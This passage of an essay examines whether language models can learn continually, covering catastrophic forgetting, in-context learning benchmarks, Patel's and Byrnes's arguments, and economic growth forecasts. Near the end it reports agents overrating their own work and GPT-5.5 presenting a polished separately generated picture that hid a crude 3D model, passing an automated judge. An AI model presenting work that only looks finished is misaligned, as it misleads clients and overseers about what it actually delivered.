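The correction enters the model's context window, the text it can use when it writes the next token. For the rest of the session, the agent has the user's exact words, including the exception, and will probably get the dates right. But the model's weights stay the same, so the correction is lost when the session ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

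An agent with a memory can also write a note, such as "first quarter = April to June", which the harness adds to the context in later sessions. The next report will then have the right dates, but the note leaves out the exception, so the report for the parent company will be wrong. Notes can also be added to tasks where they don't apply. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns that a shared memory may add a rule learned from one kind of programming problem to the prompts for other kinds. Similarly, if the agent also works for a second company, that company's reports may start the first quarter in April too.

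Finally, the developer may use the conversation in a later training run. The correction then affects the weights, but only as one of a great many examples. The next model may learn a general habit, such as asking when the financial year starts. It probably won't retain details about this particular company, and it would be a problem if it did, because the same weights serve every customer.

### Why new training erases old skills

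A model could learn from experience by updating its weights after every correction, but training a neural network on new material can overwrite what it already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts that research demonstrated it in 1989.

A small example shows how it happens. Suppose a network predicts the price of a basket of fruit using one weight for apples and one for pears. It has been trained only on baskets with one of each, which cost 4, and both weights have ended up at 2. It is then trained on a single apple sold for 3. The update raises the apple weight to 3, so the network now predicts 5 for the old basket. Weights of 3 and 1 would have fitted both prices, but the update left the pear weight at 2 because the new example contained no pear.

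The network could therefore have stored both facts, and it forgot because it learned them one after the other. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) makes the same point about real networks, which can typically do well on two tasks when trained on both together, even if training on one after the other makes them forget. In the fruit example, alternating between the basket and the apple would gradually move the weights to 3 and 1.

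Developers can avoid much of this forgetting by mixing old and new data in large batches. Khurram Javed, a co-founder of the start-up Oak Lab, gives the example of Cursor in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The software company collects data from many users of its code-completion tool and then updates the model once from the whole batch. Javed counts this as continual learning but thinks it is inefficient, because someone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

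A person learns from a single stream of experience without such batches. According to Transformer, the brain manages this partly by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, where they overlap little with old ones, while the neocortex changes more gradually. Language models have no component that serves the function of the hippocampus.

Javed's co-founder, Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable". In their design, each weight has its own learning speed, and most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. The network also keeps gaining new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually uses up the variety it started with. Javed doesn't think developers can add this to an existing model, so they would have to train a new one from scratch. The proposal is promising, but no one has yet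 done that at the scale of a leading language model.

Another approach adds new weights to the model and leaves the existing ones unchanged. A comment on Steven Byrnes's essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* describes Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI presented in February 2026. A second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for the language model, without a separate training run. This moves knowledge from the context into weights, but to match human learning, the method would have to keep working after thousands of documents, preserving early knowledge and building later knowledge on it.

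### Patel's argument about training environments

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the behaviour of the AI companies is evidence that continual learning is not close. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes an industry that builds training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic rewards that teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use before they start work. Patel argues that if models could soon learn on the job in a self-directed way, these environments would be pointless, and that if they can't, AGI is not imminent.

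Patel illustrates this with a conversation at a dinner. A biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel agrees, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training pipeline for every small task in every laboratory. Human workers are valuable because they can pick up such tasks from a few remarks and some practice.

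He also argues that hardware can't be the main obstacle in robotics, because people with very little training can operate today's robots by remote control well enough to do useful work. Yet developers have to collect data in many homes to teach a robot to fold laundry.

One reply is that teaching a model a skill once, during training, is cheaper than teaching it separately for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says that most jobs depend heavily on skills and knowledge specific to one company.

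I think Patel is right that the environments reveal a weakness in the models of 2025, but they are less informative about how long it will last. A company that expected on-the-job learning in three years would still build environments today, because customers will pay for the skills in the meantime. Patel expects human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. If a developer largely stopped building environments and its models still became good at unfamiliar software through use, that would be evidence against his view. Continued spending on environments for common tools would be little evidence either way.

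### Learning from consequences

Sutton explained a more basic objection to language models in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. He thinks intelligence consists of achieving goals by trying things and seeing what happens, whereas a language model learns what a person did in some situation. The model can predict what people would say, but in his view it can't predict how the world will respond to the model's own actions. If something unexpected happens, the model doesn't change. He also denies that predicting the next token is a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence which token comes.

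Patel replied that models trained on mathematics problems do have a goal, and that imitation gives them a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, so a system can work out the consequences of each step. In the physical world, he said, a system has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience.

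Sutton's description fits base models much better than agents, whose weights change during reinforcement learning when the programs they write fail tests. Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 is also hard to reconcile with Sutton's remark to Sequoia Capital in 2026 that no AI system has yet learned a model of its surroundings and then planned with it. His objection holds only after developers release a model, when it can no longer learn from consequences by changing its weights.

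Sutton and Javed think no amount of training can make up for being unable to learn afterward. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation and has to adjust to the agent's surroundings. Engineers can build a simulator for training, but when the simulator is wrong, a person has to notice and fix it. Javed wants agents to build their own simulators and correct them from experience.

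Sutton often cites babies, who wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples to copy. Patel objected that people also learn a lot by imitation. Nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, for instance, because it takes many steps that people have refined over generations. Sutton agreed, but regards this kind of learning as a small addition to trial and error.

### How much data children need

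Children also learn language from far less data than models do. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Michael Frank, who says that toddlers start producing understandable sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words. He says that GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator". LeCun's figure of 30 trillion words for training a large model would be a million times that amount.

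The ratio exaggerates the difference, because the large model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, while a toddler sees and touches the things people talk about and starts with whatever evolution has built into the brain. Frank's comparison at equal amounts of text is still good evidence that the training procedure is much less efficient than a child's learning.

The comparison with a toddler is weaker evidence about what a model can learn after training. A trained model can use a new word correctly after reading one definition in its prompt, so an adult starting a new job is a better comparison. The question is how much a model can learn from its context alone.

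### Byrnes on the limits of context

In his March 2026 essay, Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a longer context can't replace changes to the weights, writing that "there is no context window that can turn GPT-2 into GPT-5." He distinguishes keeping track of information from acquiring new ways of thinking. He gives the example of a 15-year-old, who can become a world expert over twenty years but couldn't do that expert's work now with any system of notes.

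Byrnes's main example is a program that learns the video game Breakout from scratch over a million steps, changing its weights as it goes. Suppose developers train a language model on a record of this process and then freeze its weights. To imitate the program as it learns, not just the finished player, the model would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes using only its temporary internal activity. He thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run it.

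He also proposes an experiment in which developers train a language model on text with all linear algebra removed and then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't build on the ideas in the books. For each token it writes, a model processes the context through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can only build on the ones before it. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. Because its weights are fixed, the model can't carry over an understanding of matrices as a student does from one day to the next. It has to work up from the beginning for every token, and Byrnes thinks it would run out of layers.

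In the comments, a critic replied that a reasoning model can pass its conclusions forward by writing them down. Once it has worked out what a matrix does, it can write a clear explanation that its early layers can then take in quickly. Byrnes answered that this only adds another page to a textbook that already contains good explanations. The critic thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own layers especially well.

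Nobody has run the experiment. Success would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view, especially if the model went on to prove results that weren't in the books. The mathematics of 2026 doesn't settle the question, because a proof can solve a famous problem by combining concepts already in the training data. Stronger evidence would be agents inventing a new concept early in a long project and relying on it for months without any training on it.

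Byrnes also says that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. If he is right, a model may be able to do a lot of skilled work without what he calls real continual learning. The agent with the quarterly reports, for example, needs to remember an exception, and a good note is enough for that.

### Tests of learning from context and notes

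The first reply to Patel and Byrnes is that learning within a long context may be enough. A commenter on Patel's essay suggests that training in many varied environments could produce agents that figure out any new situation as they go and write notes to themselves. Several tests from 2026 measure how close models are to this.

For *CL-bench* (2026), experts wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on knowledge missing from pretraining, such as the rules of an unfamiliar system, and put that knowledge in the context. The best model in February 2026, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the tasks' detailed requirements to something in the task or its context. The models had mostly failed to use information they had been given, as they did with the car wash. Twelve methods for improving this gave only limited gains over putting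 everything in the prompt.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models improve over a series of related tasks. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward for using fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

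A strong model could do well here without learning anything, so the researchers also ran each system with its memory wiped before every question. They then calculated

gain = (reward with memory − reward without memory) / (maximum reward − reward without memory)

Suppose an agent uses 9 of its 15 queries without memory, leaving 40% unused, and 6 with memory, leaving 60%. If the maximum reward is 100%, its gain from memory is 20 of a possible 60 percentage points, or 33%.

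The best system in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history in its context, had an average gain of 25.4% across six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. When the same model kept a notepad instead, its gain fell to 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate memory system, cost the most to run and gained 8.6%. Agents often kept early beliefs that feedback had shown to be wrong, and they relied too much on recent questions. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* had already found that in-context learning can suffer from its own kind of catastrophic forgetting.

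So models learn from experience without any change to their weights, but in these tests they captured only about a quarter of the possible benefit. They learned most when given the complete history, but that history can't keep growing for years. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models with reinforcement learning to write better notes, with a penalty for length so that the notes fit in the context. The author hadn't tested this and warns that such notes might become too dense for people to read.

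Asawa and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are well behind the best models of December 2026. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October, covers somewhat newer ones. Its 120 tasks come from 89 professional roles, and each has five assignments, the later ones drawing on the earlier. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

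These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of learning. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of all assignments and complete about 24% of the tasks, which is close to what happened. The agent may have learned nothing between assignments, or it may have learned enough to keep up as they got harder. Telling which would require comparing it with a copy that started each assignment without its memory, as Asawa and colleagues did. Feedback and the second try raised the systems' scores by a median of 5.3 points, but some of that gain may come just from having another attempt.

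*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), also from October, concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve over long deployments and keep repeating the same errors. If that is still true of agents with much longer contexts and better notes, it will be strong evidence against the view that context is enough. Evidence for that view would be agents with fixed weights that improve over months of work, by a larger amount with each generation of models.

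### Many copies with shared experience

A company can run thousands of copies of a model and combine what they learn. The same commenter on Patel's essay imagines a large group of agents that reviews its own work, identifies a skill it lacks, builds environments to train that skill and updates the model. If such a group needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn something but has 10,000 copies, it will still learn ten times as fast as a person would.

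This is a good answer to part of Patel's argument, because building environments would then be one way the AI system learns. But the approach depends on many chances to practise, and the commenter points out that a group of agents couldn't learn to win a war by fighting a thousand wars. The approach also doesn't help much with the biologist's slides, since only one laboratory prepares them that way. Patel agrees that sharing knowledge between copies will be a great advantage, but expects diminishing returns because the millionth AI consultant will seldom see anything new.

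Anthropic already sells a modest version of this kind of learning. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) introduced "dreaming", a feature that reviews the past sessions of a customer's agents, looks for recurring mistakes and rewrites the agents' shared notes. The customer can check the changes before they take effect. Dreaming fits Patel's prediction that laboratories would release some partial form of continual learning in 2026, although it revises the agents' notes, not the model's weights.

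Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a company that makes AI for legal work. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at about 17% or less. The notes included ways round problems with particular file types, and a few such fixes can greatly raise the completion rate of an agent that keeps failing for the same reason. This is useful learning, but we can't tell from it whether the agents' legal judgement improved.

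Pooling experience through shared updates would look inadequate if models kept improving on common tasks, but agents that had spent a year at one company were no better at its own procedures than new agents.

### Better methods from AI-assisted research

The last reply is that AI systems may help invent a method for continual learning. The commenter argues that if such a method is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, models that write all the code and analyse experiments could shorten most of that time to one to three years. Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century.

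But a researcher can work out how to build an ability without having it. Patel also wrote before models solved dozens of well-known open problems and, by Anthropic's estimate, led a quarter of the company's AI research. Continual learning also suits automated research fairly well, because tests like the one by Asawa and colleagues can score each new method. The main difficulty is that a method may work on a small model over a few days but fail on a large one over a year, and only a slow, expensive experiment can show this.

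The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even a fundamentally new approach could come soon. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *x*) chance of lasting another *x* years. The transformer, the network design behind language models, dates from 2017. Nine years have passed without an equally important advance, so the rule gives a 9/12, or 75%, chance of at least another three years without one, and a 25% chance that one arrives in that time. A single gap is too little evidence for a precise forecast, but the estimate is a good reason not to assume that a new approach must be decades away.

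Such a discovery would not surprise Byrnes, who expects someone to eventually invent real continual learning, with an algorithm that changes the weights. If models did most of the work in AI laboratories for several years and scores on other benchmarks kept rising, but the gain from experience hardly changed, that would be evidence against the hope for AI-assisted research.

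## From missing capacities to economic forecasts

An agent that repeats its mistakes is worth less to an employer than one that learns from them. In the last step of their argument, critics extend this point to the whole economy and predict that language models will fall short of forecasts that assume general intelligence, but many forecasts don't assume it. Economists' forecasts range from yearly gains too small to notice to the fastest growth in history, largely because economists disagree about which work machines can take over.

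### Acemoglu's calculation

Suppose deliveries make up 10% of a bakery's costs. If they become 20% cheaper, the bakery's total costs fall by 2%. Hulten's theorem applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. For small changes, the gain in productivity is the share of work affected multiplied by the average saving on that work.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used this theorem to make the best-known low forecast, which he first circulated in 2024. He estimated in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) that AI would affect 4.6% of work over ten years and make that work 14.4% cheaper on average. Since 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, the economy would end the decade producing 0.66% more from the same labour and equipment.

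Each of these two numbers is the product of two others. Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could speed up 19.9% of work, and assumed that using it would be profitable for 23% of that work within ten years, which gives 4.6%. He estimated the saving in labour costs at 27% by averaging the results of two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support. Labour accounts for about 53.5% of the cost of such work, so the total cost falls by 14.4%.

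*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique, puts the result at about 0.06% a year and asks why it is so much lower than other economists' forecasts. Part of the reason is that the 0.66% counts only the gains from automating more tasks and helping people with tasks they still do. It leaves out two other ways Acemoglu lists in which AI can raise productivity, improving existing automation and creating new kinds of work, as well as any speeding up of scientific research.

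Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66% may be too high, because the experiments measured tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Hard tasks, as he defines them, depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success for a system to learn from. He lowers his estimate to 0.53% to allow for smaller savings on these tasks. The estimate would fall by that much if, for example, 27% of the affected work were hard and AI saved a quarter as much on it as on easy work, since 0.66 × (0.73 + 0.27/4) ≈ 0.53. A system needs common sense to deal with unstated context, and developers can't use automatic checks to train it on work that has no measure of success.

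### What common sense would change

If common sense made the hard tasks as easy as the rest, Acemoglu's estimate would only go back up from 0.53% to 0.66%, because his calculation holds fixed how much work AI will affect. The gain would be much larger if common sense also changed the other inputs. The first row of this table is Acemoglu's estimate, and the others are made-up cases that keep his figure for labour's share of costs.

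| Case | Work AI could speed up (%) | Part of it where AI pays (%) | Labour cost saved (%) | Productivity gain over ten years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 19.9 | 23 | 27 | 0.66 |
| Checking uses up most of the saving | 19.9 | 23 | 10 | 0.24 |
| AI pays wherever it could help | 19.9 | 100 | 27 | 2.9 |
| The saving also doubles | 19.9 | 100 | 54 | 5.7 |
| AI could help with half of all work | 50 | 80 | 60 | 12.8 |

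Common sense could affect all three inputs. If a system's delivery plans might leave the milk in a hot van, somebody has to check every plan, which reduces the saving. Common sense would also raise the share of work AI could speed up, because companies could use it for tasks that nobody has fully described in writing.

The 23% comes from research on computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a custom system and could not justify the cost for a task that only a few employees did. A model that could learn each company's way of working from a few remarks would avoid most of that cost.

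The last row amounts to about 1.2% a year. In a 2023 essay on why transformative AI is hard to achieve, Ramani and Wang note that trend growth of output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. An extra 1.2% would therefore be a large gain, but far from explosive growth.

The experiments behind the 27% used models from 2023 or earlier, and current models can do much more of some jobs without help. Acemoglu's method is still useful, but the 0.66% is best read as a forecast for AI that stays about as capable as it was in 2023.

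### Errors in long chains of tasks

The amount of checking an employer has to pay for depends on how errors build up over a long job. At 99% reliability per step, an agent has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If it also notices and fixes half its mistakes, its chance of finishing with none left rises to about 61%. If it fixes nine in ten, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A modest improvement in self-checking can therefore make an agent that usually fails succeed most of the time.

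This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose an agent misunderstands one job in ten and gets 10% of the steps in that job wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, yet it completes 90% of the jobs correctly. Errors that cluster like this spoil fewer jobs, but the agent is less likely to catch them, because rechecking often leaves a mistaken assumption in place, as with the car wash. Self-checking therefore can't fully make up for missing common sense.

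A person can check the work instead, but this costs money. Suppose a job costs $100 in wages. A model does it for $2, a person spends $20 of time checking the result, and a person has to redo one job in ten for the full $100. The average cost is 2 + 20 + 10 = $32, a saving of 68%. For work that is hard to judge, such as business advice, the checker may have to repeat most of the reasoning. If checking costs $70 and three jobs in ten need redoing, the average cost is $102, and the employer loses money by using the model.

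Undetected mistakes can matter even more. If one job in 1,000 contains an undetected mistake that costs $100,000, this adds $100 to the average cost of a job. An employer might therefore reasonably refuse to use a model even if it is right 99.9% of the time.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also describes "O-ring dynamics" in white-collar work, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When one weak part can ruin a whole project, a slightly more reliable worker is worth much more, and the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value. Patel therefore thinks that comparing models with an average worker overstates their value. For the same reason, he expects the models' effect to grow very quickly once they match the best workers.

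### The work left to people

Even perfectly reliable AI might raise total output less than expected if people still have to do some of the work. Ramani and Wang imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't help with construction. Because think-pieces are a poor substitute for buildings, the economy might only double in size.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily people switch to whatever has become cheaper. If buildings double in price relative to articles, people buy 29% fewer buildings relative to articles when σ is 0.5, half as many when σ is 1 and a quarter as many when σ is 2. A standard formula combines the amount of writing, W, with the amount of building, B:

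output = [½W^ρ + ½B^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of W × B. Suppose W and B both start at 1, then AI raises W to 100 while B stays at 1 because the builders are the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Size of the economy afterwards | Share of spending on buildings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 99 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 9 |
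| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 1 |

When σ is 0.5, the economy could at most double, even if writing took no time, because construction would be a bottleneck.

The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s, and price history fits it. Ramani and Wang point out that technology has made televisions and food much cheaper, while health care and education have been hard to make more efficient. People can't easily replace medical treatment with more televisions, so the sectors that improve slowly now take a larger share of income and hold back overall growth.

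Research can have bottlenecks too. Ramani and Wang describe a project that requires both summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI does only the summarising, the next paper still has to wait for the pipetting. They cite the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, who found that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They also quote the economist Matt Clancy, who says that automating only part of the process of invention gives no acceleration.

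Clancy's conclusion holds if the share of automated work stays the same, but that share may keep rising. Suppose an economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions and people can move freely to whatever machines can't do. If machines do 90% of the work at almost no cost, people can concentrate on the remaining 10%, and output can rise tenfold. At 99%, output can rise a hundredfold. An economy that went from 90% to 99% in ten years could therefore grow by 26% a year. People can't change jobs that easily, and much of the remaining work would be physical, but the example shows that growth can be very fast well before full automation.

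### Machines that can do everything

In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding workers has diminishing returns. If machines account for a third of income, doubling their number raises output by only about 26%. But if machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output, and part of the extra output can pay for more machines. The growth rate is then

*sv* − *d*

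where *s* is the share of output that owners reinvest, *v* is the yearly output per dollar of machinery and *d* is the share of machinery that wears out each year.

Rapid growth requires AI workers that are cheap as well as able to do every job. Suppose an AI worker, including its chips and perhaps a robot body, costs $50,000 and produces $50,000 of output a year after running costs. If owners reinvest 40% of output and a fifth of the AI workers wear out each year, the economy grows by 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 = 20% a year and doubles in less than four years. But if each AI worker costs $100,000, reinvestment only replaces the ones that wear out, and the economy doesn't grow.

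Growth can also accelerate if the machines do research. A larger economy can run more AI researchers, whose discoveries make machines more productive, which enlarges the economy again. If this feedback outpaces the growing difficulty of making new discoveries, each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took four years, the second two, the third one and so on, output would mathematically become infinite after eight years. Real growth would run into physical limits long before that, but it could still far exceed 3% a year.

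Wages could fall in such an economy even as output soared, because no employer would pay a person more than the cost of a machine that did the job equally well. Labour's share of total income would then shrink towards zero.

So the two kinds of forecast differ mainly in whether they assume that machines can replace people in all the work that growth depends on. If people still have to do something essential, and nothing cheaper can take its place, that work limits output. Some jobs could stay with people without limiting output. Audiences might always prefer human actors, for example, but a shortage of actors wouldn't stop a factory from making chips.

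Byrnes thinks many economists overlook full replacement because they treat AI as another kind of equipment. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), he defines AGI as a system of chips, algorithms and possibly robots that can do "the kinds of stuff that ambitious human adults can do", such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. He accepts that no such system existed when he wrote. In the comments on the Alignment Forum copy, he compares AGI with a growing population, which raises both the demand for products and the ability to make them.

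In the comments, a professor of economics agreed that many colleagues assume AI will always be a tool. Another commenter replied that economists understand growth well but expect AI to have fewer capabilities. This commenter also thought chips and electricity could become bottlenecks, since the slowest step limits the whole process. Byrnes answered that companies, or the AI systems themselves, would redesign products to avoid shortages, and cited the brain as evidence that human-level computing doesn't need rare materials. He is probably right about the long run, but building power stations and chip factories takes years, so shortages could still delay growth considerably.

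The dispute is therefore more about AI than about economics. This partly supports the last step of the critics' argument, because forecasts of explosive growth do depend on machines with something close to general intelligence, including physical skills that language models lack. But the step doesn't apply to forecasts like Acemoglu's, which never depended on such machines.

### Large effects without general intelligence

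A developer can make up for a model's limited ability to learn by paying to train it on each job separately. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many people do the job. Suppose that building a training environment with automatic checks for one job costs $5 million. If 200,000 people do the job and the trained model saves $1,000 a year for each of them, the total saving is $200 million a year. If only five people in one laboratory do the job, the total saving is $5,000 a year, and it would take 1,000 years to recover the cost of the environment.

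Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who describes AI developers already spending billions of dollars on such training, paying doctors and other experts to write questions and example answers. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, which engineers built by writing down specialists' knowledge as rules, and reaches much the same conclusion as Patel about the models' ability to learn.

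That may be right, but the economic effect could still be very large. If the models only learned the thousand most common office tasks, they would still affect far more than 4.6% of work. Patel himself expected that by 2030 AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all knowledge work. The internet was transformative without being intelligent, and Ramani and Wang think AI can be transformative in the same way.

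The range of suitable tasks also grows as training gets cheaper. If AI agents could build the laboratory's environment for $5,000, it would pay for itself in a year. A system could then handle many small tasks without learning them the way a person does. But it would still need a way to check the results, and cheaper programming doesn't provide one for work that even experts find hard to judge.

### Why adoption is slow

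Patel argues that most companies have been slow to use models for more than a few kinds of work because the models still lack necessary abilities. He calls the usual explanation, that every new technology takes time to spread, "cope". He quotes Byrnes, who asks how skilled and enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy straight away and says that AGI could do whatever they do.

According to Patel, AI workers should be even easier to take on than people. They could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes. Hiring people is risky because it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones, but a company could start another copy of a model it already trusted. He argues that if models were like human workers, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. When he wrote this, he put AI companies' revenue about four orders of magnitude below that, but the gap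 has since narrowed a great deal.

The comparison with immigrants supports this argument less well for jobs that require a legal qualification. A surgeon who moves to another country may spend years requalifying before being allowed to operate, although the surgeon's skill hasn't changed. Immigrants can also sign contracts, hold licences and be sued for negligence. Where the law requires a qualified person to take responsibility, even an excellent AI system can't simply take over the job. The comparison works better for jobs without such rules, such as designing a website or answering customers' emails.

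Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton, defend the view that Patel rejects. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that transformative effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). In their account, a method is first invented, then developed into products, then adopted by early users. Organisations change how they work only after that. Benchmarks measure progress in the first stage, but the large economic effects come in the last.

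In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan illustrates this by comparing how many people use AI with how much they use it. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply a 25% saving while people were using AI, so the total effect was small mainly because they used it for so little of their work. These figures are from the early years of adoption and will have changed since.

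Radiology is a common example of slow change. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has hired 55% more radiologists since 2016. This fits the view that institutions change slowly, but it also fits Patel's view, because models that read one kind of scan can't do the rest of a radiologist's job. Faster reading may also increase demand for radiologists if doctors respond by ordering more scans.

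Patel also says that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He concludes that such work requires more abilities than he had realised. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that he had judged the required abilities correctly but overlooked how long companies take to reorganise.

The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption limits how fast it improves. He gives the example of self-driving cars, where a company needs experience on real roads to make its cars safer but can't put many cars on the road until they are fairly safe. If other work is like this, missing capacities slow adoption, which in turn delays the development of those capacities.

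*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The way errors compound gives this objection some support. When an agent improves from 99% to 99.9% reliability per step, its success rate on a 100-step job rises from 37% to 90%, and an employer might suddenly find it worth using. However, Narayanan and Kapoor maintain in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. Both could be right. Different jobs become worth automating at different levels of reliability, so many sudden changes in single occupations could add up to a fairly smooth change across the economy.

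In several situations, the two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Situation | If capacities are missing | If institutions are slow |
|---|---|---|
| Developers stop improving their models | Adoption soon levels off | Adoption and productivity keep rising for years |
| A new model handles unwritten context much better | Old companies use it widely within months | Little changes until companies revise their procedures and contracts |
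| New companies compete with old ones | Both have trouble using AI for the same tasks | New companies use AI for far more of the work |
| Two countries regulate the same job differently | Adoption is similar | Adoption is much faster where the rules are looser |

Researchers can already compare how new and old companies use current models. A new accounting firm has no old software to replace and no departments to reorganise. If it can hand most of its work to AI while established firms can't, that would count strongly against Patel's explanation. If the new firm also needs people to deal with unusual clients and missing information, the models probably lack something. The firms would have to serve similar clients, because a new firm might otherwise do well by accepting only simple cases.

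## What models have done in paid work and in the economy so far

Tests built from real jobs can help distinguish a model's missing abilities from slow adoption by institutions. The model gets the files and instructions straight away, so slow adoption can't explain its failures. Two such tests appeared in autumn 2025. GPT-5 did at least as well as a professional on roughly 40% of the tasks in one and 1.7% of the projects in the other.

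### Freelance projects

The harder test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 projects, most of them past work that the researchers bought from freelancers. The projects include 3D design, architecture, video and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were 29 hours and $633 because some projects were very large.

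Human evaluators compare an agent's files with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers had also tried detailed checklists, but an agent could satisfy one and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

| Agent or model | Scores published | Automation rate (%) |
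|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8 |

The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports the 2025 scores, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the newer ones. None of the models scored is as strong as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

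Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 projects and Manus's to six, so chance can't explain the rise. But the newer models also had a better harness, which included a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until it found nothing more to fix or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because agents overrated their own work and rarely examined it critically. Poor self-checking therefore lowers scores on paid work as well as on puzzles.

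One project required a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen 3D model and an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. A client who looked only at the picture might have been satisfied. An automated judge often made the same kind of mistake, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%. Training a model on that judge's verdicts would reward work that merely looks good, which is Karpathy's complaint about human feedback.

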